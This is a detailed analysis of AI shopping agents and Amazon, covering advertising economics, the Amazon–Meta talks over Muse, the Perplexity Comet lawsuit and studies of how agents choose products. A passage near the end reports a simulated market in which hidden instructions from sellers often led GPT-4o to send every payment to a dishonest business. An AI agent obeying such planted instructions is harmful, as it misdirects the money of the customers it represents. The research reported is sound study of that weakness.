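| Third quarter | $17.70 billion | $19.64 billion | 11% |
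| Both quarters | $33.39 billion | $39.45 billion | 18% |

Over the six months, advertising grew 18%, or about 19% without currency effects. Rijo reports that it had grown 22% without currency effects in each of the previous four quarters. Prime Day therefore explains most of the fall to 11%, but growth still seems to have slowed by about three percentage points, or roughly $1.1 billion over the six months. Amazon also mentioned "a couple other timing factors", which could account for some of the remaining slowdown.

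Purchases by outside agents are far too small to explain the rest. Muse was available for only about the last three weeks of the quarter. If its users had spent $500 million by October, as roughly estimated earlier, and would otherwise have spent it all at Amazon, Amazon would have lost less than $50 million in advertising revenue. Bain's estimate that agents made 0.2% of online purchases by value in November suggests a similar loss. Jassy's denial is well supported as far as buying is concerned.

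The argument is less convincing when applied to product research. Shoppers who arrive knowing which kettle ChatGPT recommended will probably see fewer sponsored listings than shoppers who start with no idea what to buy. The quarterly totals can't show how often this happens.

Amazon's own assistant could have a similar effect. The company put AI answers into its search bar in the middle of the second quarter, and far more people use Alexa for Shopping than Muse. If a shopper reads a comparison of two kettles instead of browsing a page of search results, the adverts on that page earn less. No direct evidence shows that this slowed Amazon's growth, but Jassy ruled out only outside agents as a cause.

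Jassy expects advertising growth to return to the high teens in the holiday quarter, Constantin reports. Prime Day's move does not affect that quarter's growth rate, because the sale fell before the fourth quarter in both years. Even if Jassy is right, growth will be slower than the 22% Amazon reported for the last quarter of 2025. On that quarter's revenue of $21.3 billion, the difference between 22% and, say, 18% growth is about $850 million.

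### The break-even fee

Amazon could let in an agent that shows no adverts and charge a fee to make up for the lost income. On average, the fee would need to be:

break-even fee = yearly advertising revenue ÷ yearly value of goods sold

The value of goods sold includes the full price of everything other merchants sell in Amazon's store, whereas Amazon's revenue includes only the fees it charges those merchants. Amazon does not regularly publish the total value of goods sold. If it was $800 billion in 2025, the fee would be $68.6 billion ÷ $800 billion, or about 8.6%, which is about $17 on a typical Muse order of $200.

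| Assumed value of goods sold | Fee based on 2025 advertising revenue | Fee based on the year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $700 billion | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| $800 billion | 8.6% | 9.8% |
| $900 billion | 7.6% | 8.7% |

The lower figures in the last column are probably more accurate, because the value of goods sold has presumably grown along with advertising. The fee is probably between 8% and 10% whichever year one uses.

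This fee is higher than Amazon would need, partly because it counts all of Amazon's advertising as lost. The total includes video adverts on Prime Video and display adverts on other companies' sites, which people would still see if Muse did their shopping. Amazon does not say how much of its advertising revenue comes from these adverts, but if it were a quarter, the fee would fall from 8.6% to 6.4%. Losing data on what people shop for would offset some of that reduction, because Amazon uses it to choose which adverts they see.

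The fee also depends on how many of the agent's orders are new to Amazon. Suppose Amazon earns $5 on a $100 order before advertising, plus $8.60 from adverts if a person does the shopping but nothing from adverts if an agent does. If 20 of every 100 agent orders are new, Amazon gains $100 on those and loses $688 in advertising revenue on the other 80. A fee of about $5.90 per order, or 5.9%, would cover the difference. If about 63 in 100 were new, Amazon would break even without a fee.

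More orders will count as new if people become so attached to their agents that they stop shopping at stores that block those agents. A fee that makes sense in 2026 could therefore be much too high a few years later.

Individual purchases also differ widely from the average. Someone reordering the same dog food sees few adverts before checkout, so Amazon loses little if an agent does it. Someone choosing a first pushchair might look at dozens of sponsored listings. A single fee of 8.6% would be too high for the dog food and could be too low for the pushchair.

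### Fewer visits from readier buyers

Andrew Lipsman, an independent commerce analyst, thinks agents could make retail adverts more valuable. He told Marketplace that most shoppers use AI to find products and track deals but still make the purchase themselves. They reach the online store more certain of what they want, so "every engagement on an e-commerce site becomes more valuable". On the day before Black Friday, visits from AI tools were up more than 150% from a year earlier, according to early data from Adobe.

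A blender maker that earns $20 on each sale can illustrate his argument. If one click in ten leads to a sale, the maker can afford to pay up to $2 a click, and 1,000 clicks are worth up to $2,000. Now suppose people do more of their research with AI and click only 700 times, but 15% of those clicks lead to a sale. Each click is then worth up to $3 and the total is up to $2,100, so Amazon could earn slightly more from 30% fewer clicks.

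But a shopper who has already chosen a blender may buy it with or without an advert, in which case the maker has paid $3 for a sale it would have made anyway. Advertisers that test their adverts by switching some off would eventually notice this and bid less. Lipsman's argument works better for shoppers who want a quiet blender but haven't chosen a brand.

By contrast, Sunil reports that Dan Marc, who runs the retail media company Footprints AI, predicts bigger discounts on retail adverts as people turn to chatbots and agents, and expects Amazon and Walmart to sign their largest advertisers to multiyear deals. Such deals could sustain Amazon's advertising revenue for a year or two after shoppers begin looking for products elsewhere, so quarterly growth figures would be a poor early warning of the shift.

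### Advertising inside Alexa for Shopping

Amazon's assistant lets the company keep selling adverts to people who would rather ask a question than browse. The main new advert format is the sponsored prompt, a suggested question connected to an advertiser's product, such as whether a particular blender is quiet enough for a small flat. If the shopper taps the question, the assistant answers it and the advertiser pays for the click.

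Amazon reasonably tells brands that a shopper's question already shows what they want. A request for a quiet blender under $60 that can crush ice rules out most blenders, so a seller whose blender meets all three conditions should be willing to pay more to appear. Amazon can also follow the shopper from the question to the purchase, which makes it easier to show the seller that an advert worked.

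A conversation has less room for adverts than a page of search results, which can hold many sponsored listings. An answer that recommends three blenders would look absurd with ten adverts attached. Some of the assistant's features need no browsing. When Auto Buy orders headphones at a target price, the customer sees no search results on the day of the purchase, just as with an outside agent. Amazon accepts losing that chance to show adverts in its own assistant, perhaps because the customer stays with Amazon.

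Amazon's early plans for this advertising were modest. Its internal documents projected that Rufus would produce $1.2 billion in operating profit by 2027. Even if all of that came from adverts, it would equal less than 2% of Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue. These early plans suggest that Amazon did not then expect conversations to replace sponsored listings soon, though the plans may have grown since the assistant moved into the search bar.

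The value of a prompt to a seller depends on what the shopper would have done without it. A paid prompt that introduces someone to a blender they had never heard of could easily be worth $1. But if the shopper was already reading about that blender and only wanted to know whether the jug was dishwasher-safe, the seller has paid to answer a question from someone who might have bought it anyway.

Sellers can also try to appear in the assistant's unpaid answers. Sostav expects brands to focus less on attractive pictures and emotional messages, and more on prices and structured product details that software can match to a request. For example, a company might publish its blender's noise level in decibels. This should help with outside agents too. But Amazon keeps its ranking method private, so a seller whose product is missing from an answer can't easily tell whether to improve the product page,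 cut the price or buy more adverts.

Labels are also more complicated in a conversation. In search results, a "Sponsored" label is attached to one product, and the shopper can look at the unpaid products next to it. On a suggested question, the same label would show that a seller had paid for the question to appear, but not whether the payment affected the answer. If the assistant says a blender is quiet, the shopper also needs to know whether it considered quieter ones. Labels are harder still in spoken answers, because the assistant would have to say aloud which part was an advert.

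Walmart faces the same choices. It is testing adverts inside Sparky, according to Sostav, while letting in agents that may ignore its adverts.

### The talks between Amazon and Meta

Herrera revealed on 25 November 2026 that Amazon and Meta were in talks. The talks cover how Muse would connect to Amazon's store, and the two main issues are search results and advertising. Amazon's ambitions for its own assistant also complicate the talks.

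Search results and advertising are hard to negotiate separately. If Amazon sends Muse a ranked list of kettles with sponsored ones near the top, it can keep selling those positions as long as Muse shows the sponsored kettles to the customer. If Muse gets the whole catalogue and ranks the products itself, a high position on Amazon's list is worth very little to advertisers. Amazon also has reason to want control of the ranking because it worries about the quality of Muse's choices.

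Meta would have trouble accepting Amazon's ranking as it stands. People use Muse because they expect it to act in their interest, and they would have less reason to trust it if it repeated the adverts in Amazon's app. Muse could show the adverts separately, with clear labels, and still recommend whatever it judged best. But advertisers would probably pay less for a placement if Muse might advise against the product.

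A fee would avoid that problem, but Meta and Amazon each want the other to pay it. Meta wants a cut of each transaction, while Amazon would need several per cent of each sale to replace its lost advertising revenue. On a $200 order, if Meta wanted 2% from Amazon and Amazon wanted the full 8.6% from Meta, they would start about $21 apart.

Amazon could recover the money from sellers instead of Meta. A seller who already spends $9 on adverts for every $100 of sales might accept an extra commission of $8 on orders from agents, since those orders would need no adverts. A seller who spends nothing on adverts would be worse off, and might raise prices. Nobody has reported that Amazon is considering this.

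Any deal Amazon makes with Meta will also affect its dealings with OpenAI and Google. Amazon says it applies the same policy to every outside agent, so it would struggle to refuse OpenAI and Google terms it had given to Muse. Amazon would therefore give up more by offering Meta generous terms, which may help explain why it is taking its time, even though Jassy has publicly offered to admit agents in return for a "fair exchange of value".

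Zuckerberg has sounded flexible about companies reluctant to admit Muse. Herrera quotes him as saying, "We'll work with folks on the terms that makes sense for them". Any agreement is expected to need the approval of both chief executives. The companies had announced none by early December, so Muse's users could not use it in Amazon's store on Black Friday or Cyber Monday.

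## Whether a store may shut out a customer's agent

Amazon's bargaining position with Meta depends partly on what it can do if their talks fail. Amazon can already block Muse whenever its software recognises the agent. A court order against an agent's maker would be more powerful, because the maker would have to keep the agent out of the store even when Amazon couldn't detect it. Amazon has spent more than a year seeking such an order against Perplexity. It won one in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned it in August, ruling that the customers who shop with Comet, not Perplexity, access Amazon's computers.

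Under the ruling, Amazon probably can't use two anti-hacking laws to make Perplexity stay away, but the ruling doesn't require Amazon to let Comet in.

### The lawsuit before the appeal

The dispute began before Comet. In a letter of 31 October 2025 to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, Amazon (2025) wrote that in 2024 Perplexity had ordered products for its users through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon had objected that customers could have trouble returning what they bought. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms. By early August 2025, Amazon had noticed Comet's assistant shopping in its store.

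Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 in a federal court in California. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that a trespass involving "code rather than a lockpick" is still unlawful. Perplexity had already called Amazon's legal threats "bullying".

Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the defendant before the case is decided. To get one, a company must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that is hard to undo, and that the order would be fair to both sides and in the public interest. Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, though she thought it a close question, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over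 Comet Browser Access* reports that Perplexity had to keep its agents out of the protected parts of Amazon's site, destroy the Amazon data it had obtained through those agents, and certify that it had complied.

The order never took effect. Chesney delayed it for seven days so Perplexity could appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. That court paused the order just before it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 30 March it extended the pause until it had decided the appeal. At oral argument in Seattle on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction, as Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) reports.

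### What Amazon had to prove

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1984 to deal with hacking. The law at first covered only computers that belonged to the government or held financial or national security data. It now covers any computer used in interstate commerce, including Amazon's. It is mainly a criminal law, but a business can also sue under it.

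Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, explained the Ninth Circuit's decision of 4 August for a panel of three judges. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

1. intentionally accessed a computer
2. had no authorisation to do so, or went beyond the access it had
3. obtained information as a result
4. obtained it from a protected computer
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

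Chesney had found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She counted as losses the many hours Amazon's employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. The appeals panel decided that Amazon would probably fail on the first point, so it did not rule on the others.

Amazon's other claim was under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, a similar law from 1987. Amazon argued that this law defines access more broadly and is easier to break. The panel accepted that the definition might be broader, but it held that the law still concerns whoever accesses the computer or causes the access, and concluded that this was the customer.

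The opinion is probably weakest on California's law, which also forbids causing someone else's computer to be accessed without permission. Even if the customer, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's site, Perplexity's instructions arguably cause some of what happens there. The panel spent only a paragraph on this question.

### The path between Comet, Perplexity and Amazon

The decision depends on which computers communicate with each other. Suppose a customer asks Comet's assistant to find paper towels on Amazon.

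1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon's servers send it there.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next, such as opening a particular product, and send instructions back.
4. The assistant follows the instructions in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

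The cycle repeats until the assistant has finished the task. Perplexity's servers can read the page and determine the next step, but every request to Amazon comes from the customer's computer. The judges took their clearest account of this from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and four other organisations, including Mozilla. According to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, Amazon's expert had conceded there were "no direct requests from Perplexity".

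Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser. Safari can fill in a customer's address and card number at Amazon's checkout, but nobody would say this means Apple visited Amazon. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, while Comet's assistant acts on its own. It pointed out that Perplexity had said the assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

### Why the court held that the customer accessed Amazon

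The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The panel read "whoever" to mean a person. Judge Smith wrote that the law treats the assistant as a tool, however advanced it may be, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.

This doesn't settle whether Perplexity did, because the legal definition of "whoever" that the panel cited includes companies. Perplexity could therefore break the law by using the assistant as its tool, so the panel had to decide whose tool the assistant was.

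To define access, the panel relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court had described it as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the panel held that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers, which the customer had done with the assistant's help.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies to civil cases under the CFAA because the law's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The panel thought Amazon's interpretation, even if reasonable, went far beyond the law's purpose of preventing hacking.

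Under Amazon's interpretation, a customer who asked Perplexity to buy paper towels might also be guilty of a crime, for helping it break into Amazon's computers. The panel doubted that Congress had intended this. The risk to customers is a good reason for caution, even though Amazon had sued only Perplexity.

### The two Facebook precedents

Each side relied on an earlier case that Facebook or its parent company had brought, and the panel thought neither was a close match.

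Amazon cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. It rewarded users for inviting friends and sent the invitations through Facebook. Facebook sent Power Ventures a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held the company liable for continuing after that. The users had agreed to the messages, so the case seems to show that a customer's permission isn't enough when the site objects.

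The 2026 panel distinguished the case by saying that the earlier judges had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook and had discussed only whether that access was authorised. That is true, but the panel admitted that the earlier opinion implied there had been access. It also wrote that the two cases differed "in several respects" but explained only this difference. Amazon had some reason to think the court had avoided an awkward precedent.

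Perplexity relied on *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision by a lower court. BrandTotal's browser extension recorded data that Facebook sent to people during their normal use of the site. The court held that collecting data that had already reached a user's computer was not the same as accessing Facebook's servers. The panel found that Comet's assistant "appears to do more than passive data collection". It opens pages and places orders, causing Amazon's servers to do things they would not otherwise have done.

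### Amazon's best argument

Amazon's strongest point is that Perplexity's servers direct the assistant. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that Amazon, in opposing Perplexity's appeal, described customers as intermediaries between Perplexity and the store. On this view, sending the requests through a customer's computer shouldn't matter if Perplexity decides what to request.

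The panel concluded that sending instructions is not, by itself, entering a computer. It left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself would be accessing the site, but said Amazon had not shown such control.

Amazon made the argument more specific when it asked for a rehearing by 11 of the court's judges. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* describes Amazon's example of a customer who says only "order paper towels". Perplexity's software then selects Amazon, logs in with the customer's stored details and clicks through the pages. Amazon argues that a customer who never chose to visit its store can't be the one who accessed it.

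The example shows a gap in the ruling, because the panel described a customer who directs the assistant to find something on Amazon. As agents improve, people will probably specify less. Someone might ask an agent only to keep the house stocked, leaving it to choose the products, stores and dates. It is then harder to say that the customer entered the store, since they didn't know the agent would use it.

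But the customer in Amazon's example was more involved than Amazon's description suggests, because they gave the assistant a way into their Amazon account and asked it to spend their money. If someone sends a friend out for paper towels without naming a shop, the friend is the one who enters the shop. Under the CFAA, software can't take the friend's place, so a court must decide whether the customer or the company behind the assistant accessed Amazon's site, and neither fits perfectly.

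On 10 September, the court refused to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not decide whether every criticism of it is wrong, so Amazon can make the same point about another agent.

### Harm and the public interest

Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm without an injunction. Its witnesses said the assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product for a customer. The panel thought this too abstract, and noted that customers might blame the assistant they had chosen rather than blame Amazon. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which customs officers had held up goods that a company had already promised to new customers with large orders.

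The panel was also unconvinced by the evidence on security. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Perplexity argued that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that Perplexity had dealt with them anyway. It had also told the court that Amazon had not shown any lost sales, lower traffic or dissatisfied customers in the eight months Comet had operated, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

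The opinion doesn't discuss lost advertising revenue, although outside observers think this is one of Amazon's main worries about shopping agents. Amazon might have struggled to win an injunction over that loss anyway, because courts generally reserve injunctions for harm that money can't repair, and a company can be compensated for lost advertising.

An injunction would have stopped Perplexity from fully operating a product it had spent large sums on. The panel wrote that it would also "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". These conclusions depend heavily on the panel's view that Perplexity probably broke neither law. A later court that found a violation could judge the public interest quite differently.

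### How lawyers received the ruling

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Kieran McCarthy (2026) approved of the outcome. He had called Chesney's decision "shockingly poor" for failing to engage with how agents work, and he thought the appeals court had replaced a bad precedent with a better one. But he warned that Perplexity might still lose on other grounds.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog where McCarthy wrote, was less sure. In his comments on the post, he predicted that courts would now examine exactly how much each agent's maker does for its users. A maker that does enough would become legally responsible, but nobody knows how much that is. Goldman expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs, which Meta could bear more easily than a start-up could.

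Amazon said the ruling "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers had also filed briefs in the case.

### What the ruling leaves open

The panel stressed that its ruling was narrow. It ruled on a preliminary injunction, so it judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, and sent the case back to Chesney. It considered only two anti-hacking laws. It expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for wrongs such as trespass, or whether new facts about Comet could change the result.

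Some coverage overstated the ruling. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) correctly ties it to agents that run on a shopper's own machine, but the article's subheading refers to "agent traffic no statute lets them bar". The panel didn't consider every statute, and its decision doesn't bind appeals courts in other parts of the country.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. According to Constantin's summary, Amazon says that Perplexity's own servers contradict what it told the judges. The accusation would matter most if it concerned whether those servers ever contact Amazon's directly, since the panel relied on the claim that they don't. In that case, Amazon would have to explain why its expert had conceded the point. News outlets had reported no ruling on the new complaint by early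 December.

### Agents that run on their maker's computers

Muse differs from Comet on the point that mattered most to the panel because Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, as both Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) and Meta (2026) confirm.

| | Comet | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | The customer's computer | Meta's cloud |
| Which computer requests pages from a store | The customer's | A virtual machine that Meta runs |
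| Where the next step is chosen | Perplexity's servers | Meta's cloud |

When Muse visits a store, a computer that Meta runs contacts the store's servers. The panel could say that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon, but a court could not easily say the same of Meta. Meta's second agent, Sentinel, must also approve everything Muse sends to the internet, which gives Amazon another reason to argue that Meta is in control.

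Meta could reply that each virtual machine is in effect the customer's own computer, which Meta only provides. If someone rents a computer in a data centre and uses it to visit Amazon, most people would say that person made the visit. Goldman mentions a copyright case that supports this kind of reasoning. Cablevision let customers record television programmes on its equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button.

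The panel's worry about turning customers into criminals applies equally to both designs. It would be odd if asking Comet for paper towels were lawful but asking Muse for them made the customer an accomplice to hacking, especially since many customers won't know where their agent's browser runs.

Amazon would still probably have a better case against Meta than it had against Perplexity. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. If a court found that Meta had accessed the store, it would then ask whether Meta was authorised. On that question, *Power Ventures*, a case Meta itself won, would help Amazon a great deal.

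Agent makers could respond by changing their designs. Meta plans an encrypted version of Muse for which only the customer would hold the key. That would make it easier to argue that the virtual machine belongs to the customer. OpenAI's Dots also run on cloud computers, so they raise the same question of who the machine belongs to. A company could also move the browser onto the customer's phone or laptop, as Comet does. That might be safer legally, but the agent could then stop working when the customer closed the laptop.

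### Amazon's Conditions of Use

Amazon doesn't need the CFAA to set rules for its customers. In a footnote, the panel wrote that its decision did not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon now emphasises those terms. It cites its Conditions of Use in the pop-up for people who send Muse to the store, and Constantin describes both the block and the amended complaint as relying on contract law.

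Amazon's customers agree to its Conditions of Use, so a customer who shops with a forbidden agent may be breaching that contract. The ruling makes this easier to argue because it treats the customer as the person who enters the store. Amazon could respond by cancelling the order or closing the customer's account.

But suing customers would make little sense. Someone who buys $10 of paper towels through Comet still pays the full price, and Amazon might lose about 86 cents of advertising revenue, based on the 8.6% average estimated earlier. Damages for breach of contract normally cover only the loss. Closing the customer's account could cost Amazon far more in future orders.

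Amazon would rather hold the agent's maker responsible, but this is harder because the maker isn't a party to the customer's contract. Amazon could argue that the maker wrongly encourages customers to break their agreements, a tort claim that the panel left open. It could also rely on a promise from the maker itself. Amazon says Perplexity made such a promise in the 2024 agreement to keep agents out of the store, though a court would have to decide whether that agreement was binding and covered Comet.

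Goldman sees a difficult choice for the courts. If websites can restrict ordinary visits through their terms, people could get into legal trouble for failing to read the terms of every site they use. But Amazon told Perplexity very clearly that it did not want Comet in its store, and Goldman asks why the law shouldn't support such a clear wish. He also notes that website owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors but tend to claim more than they need.

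### Blocking without a court order

A store can also shut out an agent by refusing to serve it. When the agent's browser requests a page, the store's servers can send a warning or nothing instead. The Ninth Circuit decided only whether Amazon could get a court to stop Perplexity, so the ruling leaves Amazon free to block any agent it can recognise. Whether competition law limits a store as large as Amazon is a separate question.

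A technical block doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but the store has to tell the agent apart from a person. Amazon's robots.txt file relies on agents complying with it, and eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* describes it as not legally binding.

Comet's requests are difficult for Amazon to recognise because they come from customers' own computers through what looks like an ordinary browser, and Perplexity chose not to include a label identifying when an agent is active. Muse's requests come from Meta's cloud, which should make them easier to recognise. Muse is therefore probably more exposed than Comet to both a lawsuit and a block.

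Stricter checks would catch more agents but also turn away some people doing their own shopping. An injunction would spare Amazon that problem by making Perplexity responsible for keeping Comet out.

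## How well shopping agents choose and for whom

When Amazon blocks an outside agent, how much customers lose depends on how well that agent would have shopped for them. Amazon argues that its own assistant chooses better because it knows what the customer has bought before. Perplexity argues that customers are better off with an agent that doesn't work for the shop. The most detailed tests use simulated stores and the language models behind agents, rather than Alexa for Shopping or Muse. They suggest that agents follow clear instructions well, but that a product's place on the page and the wording of its description can also affect what they buy.

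### Choosing from a page of products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* Each page showed eight products, based on real Amazon listings, in two rows of four. The agent looked at a screenshot and bought one product for a shopper who had given no particular requirements. The researchers shuffled the products at random, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", an endorsement from the store. They ran 500 trials for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with each of three models.

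To separate the effects, they gave every product a score, U, which adds up the influence of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. They then assumed:

chance of buying a product = exp(its U) ÷ sum of exp(U) for all eight products

The table shows what happens, on their estimates, to a product that the agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
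|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models bought more from the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to buy it.

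The same scores show how much a position is worth in money. For Claude, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, while a price rise subtracts 1.623 times the logarithm of the new price divided by the old one. The two effects cancel out when the new price is about 2.1 times the old one, so a seller whose product moved to the top row could roughly double its price and sell as often as before. With Gemini, the seller could raise the price by only about 17%.

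A seller who pays Amazon for a listing gets a better position along with the "Sponsored" label. On these estimates, if the seller of a bottom-row product with a 10% chance of selling bought the sponsored place directly above, that chance would rise to about 25% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and only 11% with Gemini. Amazon could therefore still sell positions to brands that want to reach some agents, at least until the agents' makers correct their bias towards certain positions.

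The store's own endorsement is a more powerful tool, since the store decides which products get it. A store could use it to steer outside agents towards its most profitable products without blocking them. The models didn't favour Amazon's own brand by themselves, at least among staplers. In a separate test of which products sold best, they never bought the Amazon Basics stapler.

Allouah and colleagues also set up pages where only one product was the right choice. The newest models almost always respected a budget, brand or colour, but did worse when they had to notice a small advantage unprompted. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper but otherwise identical product about 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed a rating that was 0.1 higher in 28.7% of trials. Older models made far more mistakes (Claude Sonnet 3.5 overlooked a 1% discount more than 63% of the time), so the models of late 2026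 may well have stopped making most of these errors. The errors would also cost shoppers little, since a 1% discount on a $50 kettle is 50 cents.

The position effects may be harder to remove. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The effects persisted even when agents received a ranked list of product data instead of a page, so connecting an agent directly to a store's systems would give it accurate prices but would not remove its preference for certain positions on the list. Telling the agents to put price first, however, made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by endorsements, so a customer who asks for "the cheapest quiet kettle" will probably get better service than one who asks for "a good kettle".

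### What a better description is worth

In another part of the study, a second AI rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically clear effect, but a few had very large ones, including one that raised an iPhone cover's share of Gemini's purchases by 23.6 points. These gains would presumably shrink if every seller rewrote its descriptions, because the products' shares can't all go up.

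In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed a model two equally good products, added a one-sentence claim to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. The price increase measured the claim's value. With GPT-4o, calling headphones a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers was worth about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation from audio experts was worth about 20%, but a warning that few were left was worth less than 2%. With Claude Sonnet, the expert recommendation was worth only 1.6%.

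An agent may be right to pay more for a best-seller, since popular products may be better. But the seller writes the best-seller claim. The researchers treated every claim as true, while an agent in a real store would have to check it.

GPT-4o, the model they tested most thoroughly, was already old by October 2026, but newer models have similar weaknesses. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models from three providers on nudges, which are design features meant to influence a choice without restricting it. The models were highly susceptible, and longer reasoning changed which nudges worked but did not make the models immune. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) found that nudges also affect a newer kind of model, which picks among options quickly without writing text.

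### Taking the first offer

An outside agent's main advantage is that it can compare many sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market run by Microsoft researchers. Customers' agents searched for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. A purchase had value to the customer only if it included everything they had asked for, and a lower price left them better off.

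The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers more than most, took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third one's 13.3%. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time, without waiting to see if a better one would come.

The order of the search results, by contrast, made almost no difference to the leading models. That seems to conflict with ACES, but the ACES agents had to buy straight from the page, while these agents could ask businesses questions first.

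More choice also made the results worse. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was set to do minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome. This partly supports Amazon's argument, because a store with good search and a customer's order history could supply a better shortlist, though only from products it knows about.

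A shopper who asks Muse for the cheapest pushchair at five stores gains little if Muse buys from whichever store replies first. But the experiment used fairly basic agents, and a company could program its product to wait for all five prices before choosing. Dishonest sellers may be harder to deal with. Some businesses in the simulation wrote descriptions containing fake awards or hidden instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send every payment to the dishonest business.

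### What an agent gives away

People who want good advice from an agent have to tell it something about themselves. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) studied how much of this information a seller can infer. They call an agent's tendency to shop the way the person it represents would "role coherence." An agent buying headphones for a student on a tight budget hesitates over an extra $40, while one buying for an audiophile asks about lossless sound. The seller can guess each buyer's budget even if the agent never mentions it.

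The researchers wrote descriptions of six customers and assigned each a maximum price, from $50 for the student to $500 for the audiophile. The buying agent saw the description but not the price. After the buying agent talked to a seller's agent, another agent read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. Its estimates rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar in the assigned maximum (a slope of 1.00) and were off by $48 on average. When the researchers instead gave the buying agent an exact budget and told it to keep that secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar in the budget.

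Removing the customer's job, possessions and lifestyle from the transcript barely helped hide their limit (the slope was still 0.93), because the agent's questions and reactions to prices were enough to reveal it. A customer may therefore keep their limit more private by giving the agent a secret number than by describing their life, although the agent then knows less about what they would like.

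These results probably overstate how much a store could learn about a real person. The researchers invented both the customers and their maximum prices, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every part. Its estimates of what an audiophile would spend may therefore have fit the simulated customers better than they would fit real ones. The seller in the experiment couldn't raise its prices, but a real store might use such an estimate to decide who gets a discount or which headphones to show first.

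### Audits of ChatGPT, Gemini and Rufus

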